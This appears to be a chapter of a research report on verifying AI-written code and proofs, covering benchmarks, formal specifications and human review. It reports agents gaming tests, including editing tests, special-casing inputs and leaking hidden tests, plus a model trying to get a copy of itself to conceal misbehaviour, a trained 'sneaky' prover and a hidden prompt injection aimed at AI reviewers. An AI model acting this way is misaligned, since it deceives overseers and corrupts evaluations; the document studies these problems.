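It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed a test honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests to contradict the task. For `largest`, such a test might expect 9 for the list [3, 8, 5]. They told the agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions.

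When the researchers changed one expected result in each SWE-bench task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. In another version, they kept the original test and added one that required a different result for the same input, and GPT-5 still passed 54% of the time. On short, single-file problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%.

Agents sometimes edited the tests or wrote special cases for the test inputs. Others returned an object that counted as equal to anything, or counted a test's calls to the function and gave a different answer each time. Making the test files read-only doesn't prevent these last two methods, because neither requires changing the files. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

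The instructions also mattered a lot. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to implement the function and leave the tests alone. With strict instructions to stop and report a faulty test, it cheated 1% of the time. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, similarly strict instructions lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

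### How to score a model that cheats

METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

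| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting cheating as success assumes the model could have solved all of them. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

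METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's software abilities were not far beyond its rivals'. The lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post, but says it changed no conclusions as a result.

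### What a rationale adds

Suppose a model writes `largest` for a shop's accounts and explains, "I start from 0 because every amount is positive." A reviewer who knows that refunds appear as negative amounts can spot the mistake without running anything, and can add the missing test. If the model instead writes, "This returns the largest number in any list," the reviewer may feel reassured and look less closely.

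A rationale is therefore most useful when it gives specifics, such as the plan, the assumptions and the reason for each change. For example, the SymPy patch might have come with a note that it skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. A reviewer could then have asked what happens to points whose coordinates really are imaginary, a case the tests never covered.

A trace can also show that a pass means less than it seems to. In one SWE-bench Verified task on Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its trace shows something the code alone would not, that the model remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model had seen information about the fix in training.

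Letting a model explain why it can't do a task may also reduce cheating. *ImpossibleBench* tested this by letting agents flag an error in the task and stop. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The same researchers had language models look for cheating in the agents' attempts. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger tasks, where a reviewer would most need help. METR reports that, in incidents at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model that does this might also write a misleading explanation of its code.

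These studies show that text from a model can expose a problem and that monitors can miss problems. They don't show whether explanations help people on balance, because none of them compared how many bugs human reviewers found in the same code with and without an explanation. A good experiment would include wrong explanations as well as right ones, because a reviewer won't know in advance which they have.

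A reviewer can treat an explanation as a list of claims to test. To test the claim that a program "works for any list", for example, the reviewer can try an empty list, a list with one item and a list containing negative numbers. Even a false explanation can be useful if it leads someone to run the test that disproves it.

### What tests rarely reach

A program can give the right results and still be hard for other people to understand or change. In METR's study of SWE-bench patches, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality (such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's standards), damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue.

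METR had already adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which human programmers normally can do. The newest agents dated from late 2025.

Tests can also miss faults in concurrency, where several parts of a program run at the same time. Suppose a gift card holds £50 and two purchases of £30 arrive together. If the program reads the balance for both before it subtracts either, both purchases go through and the card shows £20 left. If the purchases arrive a moment apart, the program correctly refuses the second. The same test can pass or fail depending on timing. If the bad timing happens once in 10,000 runs, repeating the test 100 times has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

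Security is also hard to test, because attackers look for inputs that nobody tested. A website's search box might work for thousands of ordinary words but let someone type text that the database runs as a command. *SWE-ABS* warns that patches which pass weak tests may leave out the checks that prevent this kind of attack. Developers can test for attacks they know about, but ruling out every harmful input takes a proof. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tries to bring machine-checked proofs to the SWE-bench tasks.

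## Proving programs correct and writing the specification

Unlike testing, formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The proof doesn't show that the specification is the right one, and AI systems now often write the specification as well as the program.

### How a program proof works

A formal specification usually consists of a precondition, which must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which must then be true of the output. Computer scientists write {P} C {Q}, called a Hoare triple, to mean that if the precondition P holds and the program C finishes, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. Showing that the program finishes takes a separate argument.

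Here is a function that finds the largest number in a list, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures best in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= best
{
  best := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant best in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= best
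  {
    if a[i] > best { best := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list has at least one item. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition that the result is in the list and no item is larger than it.

The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, statements that are true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The last one states that no item before position i is larger than `best`. Dafny needs invariants because a loop can run any number of times, so it can't follow every possible run. It checks them in three steps:

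1. The invariants hold at the start, when `best` is the first item and i is 1.
2. If they hold at the top of the loop, they still hold after one more pass. The next item is either no larger than `best` or replaces it.
3. When the loop ends, they imply the postcondition. By then i equals the length of the list, so "every item before position i" means every item.

This is a proof by induction, so it covers lists of any length. Dafny turns each step into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that would make a formula false. If the solver proves that none exist, Dafny accepts the step.

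The faulty version in the previous section, which started from 0, would fail at the first step because 0 might not be in the list. The precondition also rules out empty lists, since Dafny rejects any call to the function unless it can prove that the list has an item.

A human-readable rationale can include what the formal text leaves out. For example, a comment that `best` holds the largest item so far helps a reader follow the proof. The rationale might also give the reason the list is never empty: the shop runs the program only on days with a sale. The precondition depends on that claim, which Dafny can't check, so a person should check it.

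### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Verus is a verifier for the widely used programming language Rust. Like Dafny, it relies on a solver, and the programmer supplies invariants and other hints. Verus also has to account for limits on the size of integers. For example, a program might find the middle of a list by calculating (lo + hi) / 2. This works with Dafny's integers, which have no maximum, but in Rust the sum could be too large for its type, so Verus requires a proof that it isn't.

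In Lean, the author builds a proof from tactics and the kernel checks it. *SWE-Proof* notes that a solver is faster, but leaves the programmer with no recourse if the solver runs out of time. According to *AlgoVeri* (2026), the main barrier for AI models is syntax in Dafny and Verus, and finding a proof in Lean. *VERINA* (2025) points out that Lean is also used outside mathematics. For example, the tool Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean so that people can prove things about them.

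### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output is in order:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |out| ==> out[i] <= out[j]
```

A program that always returns [1, 2, 3] meets this specification, and so does one that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

Requiring the output to have the same length as the input isn't enough, since [0, 0, 0] would still be an acceptable result for [3, 1, 3]. Requiring the same values as well would still allow [1, 1, 3]. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, with every value appearing the same number of times in both. Dafny can express this in one more line:

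```
ensures multiset(out) == multiset(items)
```

AI systems make the same kind of mistake. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return a shortest list from a collection. The AI-written postcondition required the result to have the right length but didn't require the result to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

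### Other ways a specification can fail

A specification is vacuous, meaning that any program meets it, if no input satisfies the precondition or every output satisfies the postcondition. A specification can also be too strong. If a sorting specification required each item to be larger than the one before, no program could meet it for a list with duplicates.

An inconsistent specification contains requirements that no program can meet. One cause is writing "and" where the author meant "if". Suppose a specification requires that, for every number i, i is a position in the list *and* the item there is no larger than the next one. No list satisfies this, because some numbers aren't positions in it. The correct version requires that *if* i and i + 1 are both positions, the item at i is no larger than the item at i + 1. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found "and"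 in place of "if" in the specifications of 15 problems in one benchmark.

Even the complete sorting specification omits some requirements that matter. It doesn't limit running time, so a program could satisfy it by trying every possible order until it found the right one, though 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. It doesn't limit memory either. If the routine sorts customer records by surname, the specification doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first.

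A proof also assumes that the program's environment behaves as expected, including the compiler, the hardware and any unverified library. A proof that one gift-card purchase works correctly on its own wouldn't rule out two simultaneous purchases spending the same £30.

### What AI systems can write

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on a cleaned subset. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

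| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

No single model reached the paper's headline results, which are the figures in the last column. The comparison between languages is also rough, because AI models had translated many of the tasks from one language to another. When the researchers inspected a small sample of successes, they found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. About a quarter of these valid proofs therefore proved something other than what the original task required.

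Two other benchmarks from 2025, both in Lean, also require the model to write the specification. *VERINA* has 189 tasks and *CLEVER* has 161. In *CLEVER*, the model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one of the 161 tasks.

Sosso and colleagues repeated the test with three AI agents that could search Lean's library and see its error messages. The best result was 59 complete successes. The audit also found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were flawed, and *CLEVER*'s creators accepted all of these findings. On the 78 tasks with a sound reference and no other defect, an agent running GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct 72 times (92%).

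Sosso and colleagues also report a success rate of up to 96.2% when agents worked from their own specifications. This figure is less reliable because it depends on the agents' judgement that those specifications were valid. The agents also proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the flawed reference specifications, so completing a proof often did not expose a bad specification.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) measured each skill separately on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Verus. For the proof task, the model received a correct program and specification. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed in one attempt.

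| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5 | 57.2 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4 | 27.2 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 22.6 | 12.9 | 3.7 |

A model with a verifier can do more than its result on a single attempt suggests. On a subset of 200 tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate for proofs rose to 48.5% when it could revise a failed proof up to ten times. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code less often from a formal specification (77.4%) than from an English description. Models often copied number types from the specification into the program, which failed to compile because those types exist only in Verus specifications.

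Tools seem to help with specifications too. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 22.6% in *VeriContest*. This time it had documentation and could run Verus as it worked. The tasks and scoring differed, but the gap suggests that unfamiliar syntax caused many of the earlier failures.

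Syntax doesn't fully explain the faulty specifications. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in Python, 153 (82%) of the 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. A model can evidently write a correct program without being able to state precisely what the program should do. All of these models now have successors, so current systems may do better.

### Testing a specification

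Some checks of a specification need only the verifier. Wang and colleagues had Verus try to prove that a precondition was always false or that a postcondition was always true. Of 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted, only 104 had a specification that failed this check, so completely vacuous specifications were rare.

Specifications that are partly wrong are more common, and finding them takes examples. Agarwal and colleagues use four kinds of test, which they illustrate with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number isn't there:

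- The precondition should accept valid inputs. One that requires a strictly increasing list wrongly rejects a list with duplicates.
- The precondition should reject invalid inputs. One that checks only the length wrongly accepts an unsorted list.
- The postcondition should accept correct outputs. One that always requires a position in the list wrongly rejects −1.
- The postcondition should reject wrong outputs. One that accepts any matching position wrongly accepts the third 20 in a list when the answer is the first.

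GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted every test case they should accept on 76.6% of tasks. That fell to 57.8% when the specifications also had to reject every test case they should reject. Many of the cases to reject came from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors look for inputs that make one another's solutions fail. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications by reading them, it approved 49 of the 191 that failed a test.

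Testing a specification against wrong outputs can also expose mistakes that experts overlook. This way, Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions that human review of their own benchmark had missed. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for both if the number is absent, but the specification accepted −9 and −8.

Another way to check a specification is to run the verifier on programs known to be wrong, since a good specification should make the proof fail. *SWE-Proof* does this with the code from before a bug was fixed, and with versions of the corrected code that differ by one operator. In the `Largest` function, for instance, changing `>` to `<` should break the proof. A sorting specification fails this test if it accepts a program that returns an empty list.

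To find out how much such examples miss, Wang and colleagues made small changes to 395 good specifications, producing 943 altered versions. Their test cases caught 81.8% of these. For example, they missed a version without the requirement that N be greater than 0, because every invalid input in the tests also broke another rule.

The tests caught none of the 72 postconditions that had become too strong. These required something extra that the program already did, so its correct outputs still passed. For example, a sorting program might happen to keep customers with the same surname in their original order. If the specification mistakenly requires this, that program's outputs won't reveal the mistake, but outputs from a different correct program might.

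Only 42.3% of the programs that Verus accepted passed all of the researchers' checks of the specification, but the rest weren't necessarily wrong. About 24% had a concrete counterexample or a provably vacuous specification. Most of the others failed only because Verus couldn't prove that their specification matched a reference. Some of the references were themselves suspicious, and when the researchers reviewed 61 of these, they identified probable defects in 36. The models were also fairly old and included GPT-4o.

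### Verifying changes to real software

People have verified operating-system kernels and distributed systems, but most benchmarks of AI-written proofs use single functions. *SWE-Proof* extends verification to the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Proving a whole project correct would be impractical, so *SWE-Proof* covers only the new or changed code. It treats the behavior of any existing function this code calls as an axiom, which is assumed without proof.

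In one issue, a plotting library cut off the top of some histograms. The specification requires a box that contains every point of the plot and has a point on each side. The proof takes as an axiom that an existing function, in a certain mode, returns all the points. The researchers tested such axioms, without proving them, by running the real functions on many inputs and looking for violations. They also had to check, again without a proof, that the verified version, written in Lean or another language with a verifier, matched the Python patch.

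The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how valuable a correct specification can be:

| Condition | Issues resolved, according to the tests |
|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0% |
| The model writes its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The model receives a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification systems. Part of the improvement came from learning which functions to change, but a correct specification added about 7 points more than that information alone.

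Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote passed an audit by other models. The most common fault was leaving out some of the functions involved. An implementation could then be proved to meet the specification without fixing the issue. Specifications failed the audit for 92% of unresolved issues and 51% of resolved ones, so a bad specification often accompanied a patch that passed the tests.

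The study claims that formal specifications catch errors that English ones miss, but its evidence for this is weaker. With a specification in structured English, the model passed the tests on 97.8% of issues, slightly more than with a formal one. That score fell to 80.0% when an auditor searched for differences between each patch and the original fix. With formal specifications, the score fell by only about a point, but the check there was a proof that the code met the specification. A patch could pass that check and still differ from the original fix in ways the specification allows.

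The researchers also applied the method to SWE-bench Pro, where the average task adds or changes nine functions and 146 lines. It worked for 242 of the 266 Python tasks. It failed on 22 of the others because preconditions and postconditions couldn't describe the change, for example when it only renamed code or altered a side effect.

These are among the largest AI-assisted verification projects on real software so far, but they consist of many separate patches and don't verify a complete system. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also works within an existing code repository, using a benchmark called Dalek Bench in which models complete and repair Lean proofs.

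### Someone has to read the specification

A verifier can compare a program with a specification, or one specification with another, but not a specification with an intention that nobody has written down. The bill-splitting program that loses a penny could still be proved correct against its specification if the customer never mentioned that the shares must add up to the bill. A second formal specification doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check that against the intention too.

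Written descriptions can also have more than one reasonable meaning. Sosso and colleagues found 13 *CLEVER* tasks in which the reference specification was sound but no agent-written specification matched it, because the description was ambiguous. Most of these disagreements concerned edge-case inputs. Someone has to choose one meaning before there is a definite statement to prove.

Supporters of verification can reply that a specification is often much shorter than the program, so it's easier to read. For sorting, the same two-line postcondition works for a ten-line routine and for a heavily optimised one a hundred times as long. The reader can also ignore the proof, however long it is.

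But checking the specification instead of the program may not save the reader much work. In *VeriContest*, the median specification has 26 lines, compared with 33 for the median program and 94 for the median proof. A specification for a program that calculates income tax would have to include most of the tax rules, so it might be about as long as the code. Even a short specification may depend on long definitions or on axioms about other software, which the reader also has to check.

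Even short specifications can be hard to read correctly. Half of *CLEVER*'s reference specifications were flawed, even though people had written them for small, familiar problems. In many cases the fault was a misplaced "and" or a missing bracket. Omissions are even harder to spot, because everything on the page is correct. For example, if a specification requires only that a sorting routine's output be in order, a routine that always returns the empty list satisfies it, and the reader has to think of that case without any prompt from the text.

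## People as checkers: readable reasoning and the limits of review

People read specifications and formal statements, and they are still the main check on the many proofs and programs that nobody has formalised. How well they can check this work depends on how clearly a model writes and how much it writes. In 2026, the amount of text has become at least as serious a problem as unclear writing.

### How training affects readability

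An outcome reward does not depend on whether people can read the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, which was a fairly mild symptom, since anyone who knows both languages can still follow the argument. The problem was worse in many of the 14 reasoning models studied in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025). They drifted into passages that neither people nor other models could understand, especially on harder questions, and then gave a readable final answer.

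These passages had some use, because accuracy fell by about half when a model had to answer from only the readable parts of its traces. But when Jose sampled several traces for each question, the less readable ones were no more likely to be right. It is therefore unclear whether the models needed the odd wording or just tended to produce it.

Anyone who only wants to check a proof can ignore the trace and read the written-up solution, but training can make the solution harder to check too. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a strong model on school-level word problems, rewarding it only for right answers. After this training, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging the model's solutions.

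### Training a model to be checkable

The same team then tried to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. They repeated these steps:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
2. Train a "helpful" prover, which earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Train a "sneaky" prover, which earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
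4. Go back to step 1 and include the new solutions from both provers.

In the pencil problem, a sneaky prover might write "36 pencils bought, 15 + 2 = 17 given out, 19 left". If the verifier accepts this, the sneaky prover is rewarded, and the next verifier learns to reject the trick. The helpful prover then does best by spelling out that 15 pupils get 2 pencils each, because the verifier is now more likely to reject a vague solution. The verifier needs to be small, since a strong one could solve the problem itself and wouldn't depend on a clear argument, while a weak one is closer to the position of a busy reader.

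Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the training had not used their judgements. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for right answers.

People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the procedure also produces a model that is good at misleading them, and a developer would have to keep that model out of use. The method also needs problems with known answers. A small verifier can follow a well-explained solution to a school problem, but it might not be able to follow a research-level proof, however clearly written. If it could not, its ratings would not help train the prover to write clearly.

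### Shorter traces and readable ones

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) worked at a far larger scale, training a trillion-parameter model with rewards rather than human-written solutions. The basic method produced very repetitive traces with little structure.

Part of the cause was the training rule, which at first added up the learning signal over every token. This helps a base model that writes too little, but it gives a correct solution of 10,000 tokens ten times the weight of a correct one of 1,000. In a later stage the researchers divided the signal by the solution's length, so that both counted equally. Between the two stages, they took the model's shortest trace that reached the right answer to each problem, had the model remove whatever it identified as redundant, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the shortened traces.

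The model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1% after the shortening and to 92.5% after the next stage. This looks better than the trade-off that Kirchner and colleagues found, but a shorter trace isn't necessarily easier to check, because a model can save tokens by leaving out steps that a reader needs.

Another language model judged comprehensibility by comparing the new model's traces with those of four strong competitors on 90 AIME problems, and it clearly preferred the new model's traces in all four comparisons. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that people would find them easier to follow, but no people took part. A language model may favour headings such as "Step 1", which the new model had started to write spontaneously, whether or not they help anyone find a mistake.

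In another, less direct test, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 78.4 after training on 100,000 of the new traces, and 72.6 after training on 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1. The new traces were evidently better training material, but clarity may not be the reason, because R1 is an older and weaker model. The work still lacks an experiment like the one Kirchner and colleagues ran, in which people had limited time to check solutions, some of them wrong.

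### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

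First Proof's organisers needed 30 experts to referee 39 solutions in its second batch. At that rate, refereeing 722 manuscripts would take about 555 experts. The real number could be much higher, because the longest human proof in that batch had eight pages, while many of OpenAI's papers have more than 100, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

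Just finding the important papers takes time. OpenAI provided a guide of about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even reading the abstracts was overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven significant, and only one had a formal verification in Lean.

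Lean could do much of the checking, but it covers less than half of the release. According to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results have a formalisation. The Xena blog counts Lean code for 40% of the manuscripts, and Hindustan Times counts 127 of the 372 problems (34%). These figures measure different things, and OpenAI has promised more formalisations, but by any of them most of the results still need a human reader.

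OpenAI made the first corrections within a day. It withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which relays *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems. If the company is right, the episode provides little evidence of how well outside readers are managing to check the papers.

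Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read the other 705 carefully in a day. Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean code.

He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the successes. Suppose the model produced a wrong proof for each of 3,600 problems, and OpenAI's screening let 2% of them through. Then 72 of the published results would be wrong. If the model had usually reported that it had found no proof, far fewer would be wrong. Readers can't tell these cases apart without seeing what the model produced for the rest of the 4,000 problems.

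### When the writing no longer shows the quality

Experts who have opened the papers disagree about how readable they are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

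Editors have good reason to use the quality of a paper's writing as a filter. Someone who can't do the mathematics usually can't write about it well either and tends to stress the wrong things, so a referee could often reject a hopeless paper after a page. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, made this point in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* and added that "AI has broken that signal". In his experience, AI models sound convincing whether they are right or wrong.

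The October papers suggest that bad writing is no longer a reliable sign of bad mathematics either, because some of the badly written ones contain excellent results. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford counted dozens of remarkable results, according to *« De la pure folie »* (2026). One paper proves a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis in 49 pages. Maksym Radziwiłł, also of New York University, said a few weeks later that he had condensed the argument to half a page, as Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports. An editor who judged the paper by its writing might have rejected it. Yet it was apparently one of the better written papers, since OpenAI's staff had edited the write-up on the zeta function for readability.

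A reader who is short of time could give the manuscripts to another model. When *Information Age* did this, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled at least one of the most prominent results "a serious hallucination". Someone who can't follow the paper can't tell whether that judgment is correct.

Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer with hidden instructions, a trick that has no effect on a proof assistant. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how Nick Brown, who investigates suspicious research, found such an instruction in a figure of a preprint, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. It told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and be favourable. A journal published the paper and later retracted it.

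### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians had already tried to influence how companies release such results. The Leiden Declaration, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) dates to June 2026, named five risks. In August, OpenAI responded in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts it was publishing. That was a fairly safe promise, because there were only ten results and all came with Lean proofs.

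After the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, OpenAI helped set up an independent group of nine mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. On 29 September the group published recommendations that AI companies release results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and not turn breakthroughs into marketing. It also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models.

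OpenAI says it drew on this advice a week later. It published estimates of the computing power, the number of problems attempted, and abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. But the whole release came from a proprietary model. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, wrote in *Slopocalypse* that the company had ignored the recommendations completely. That seems too harsh given those disclosures. The group left it to the mathematical community to judge.

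### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it has a mass gap, meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved existence. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists but not to the public. The committee members said they wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before they released it, Hindustan Times reported.

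This avoided the large amount of unchecked prose that had annoyed people three weeks earlier, but it gave everyone else no way to examine the claim. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), another of Woit's posts, the advisory group called for immediate release.

On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published the Lean code, which has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the committee's members had compared the formal statement with the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which is 1,147 pages long. The five members relied on Lean to check the argument and on their own reading to check the theorem's meaning, which was a sensible way to divide the work on a proof of that length.

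The main dispute is also about the meaning. Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI has not solved even the existence half of the prize problem. Mathematicians often construct an object by making better and better approximations to it. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of the approximations has a limit, but it may reveal little about what the limit is like. Under the official description of the problem, such an argument is not enough unless the author also establishes properties of the limit. Woit says that OpenAI's proof shows only that a limit exists.

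The experts on the other side are hard to dismiss. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". Checking the proof in Lean can't settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept the theorem in the code and still disagree about whether it answers the question.

About a month after the announcement, the committee gave in to criticism and released the written proof. By then the secrecy had lost much of its purpose, because other groups had used AI agents to derive similar documents from the Lean code within hours of the code's publication. The committee also released assessments of OpenAI's related claims about other theories, which Woit's post on the release, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, calls highly incomplete.

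### Too much code to review

Software teams run short of reviewers in the same way. Suppose a team used to review 20 changes a week, at an hour each, and AI tools raise the number of new changes to 50 a week, but the reviewers have only 30 hours a week. The team can let the backlog grow by 20 changes a week, cut each review to 36 minutes, or accept some changes unread.

Reading all the code in a larger project may not be realistic. One engineer supervised a 535,496-line port (a rewrite for another language or system) of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. At 300 lines an hour, reading that much code once would take nearly 45 working weeks of 40 hours. A port is easier to check by other means than a new program, because a developer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

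A good rationale can reduce reviewers' work by showing them where to look. In a change of 2,000 lines, perhaps only 40 affect how much a customer is charged, and a reviewer with half an hour should spend most of it on those. But the reviewer then depends on the model to identify the lines that matter. If coding agents explain the hardest step too briefly, as the AI systems in First Proof often did, their explanations will direct attention to the wrong places. A team could guard against this by choosing the risky areas itself, such as payments and passwords, and reading every change to them regardless of the explanation.

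Maintenance also gives people a reason to understand code that they may not have for a theorem. A correct proof stays correct even if nobody looks at it for 20 years, but someone will have to change a program when the tax rules or the customers' wishes change. If nobody on the team knows why the code works, they can ask a model to change it and rerun the tests, but they will then depend even more on the tests.

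### What a proof is for

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, gave the classic statement of this view in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), where he argued that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 mathematicians reduced it to thousands of cases and had a computer check them. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the result, and arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, which the computer check did not explain.

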